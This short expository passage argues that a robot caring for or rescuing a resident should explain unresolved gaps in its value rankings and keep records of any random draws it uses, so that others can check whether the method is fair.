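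The robot should also say why the ranking has a gap, if its designers recorded the reason. When the gap is tentative, the robot can name the missing fact, such as how much she minds the tracker, and somebody can find it out. When the designers considered the question fully and still can't rank the two values, the robot should tell her that too, so she doesn't assume an expert has settled it for her.

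A rescue robot has to act first and report later, so it should save the digits and result of any draw as it goes. Other people can then check the method. For example, if the resident has gone out on 80 of the last 100 afternoons under a supposedly even lottery, something other than chance is almost certainly affecting the results.
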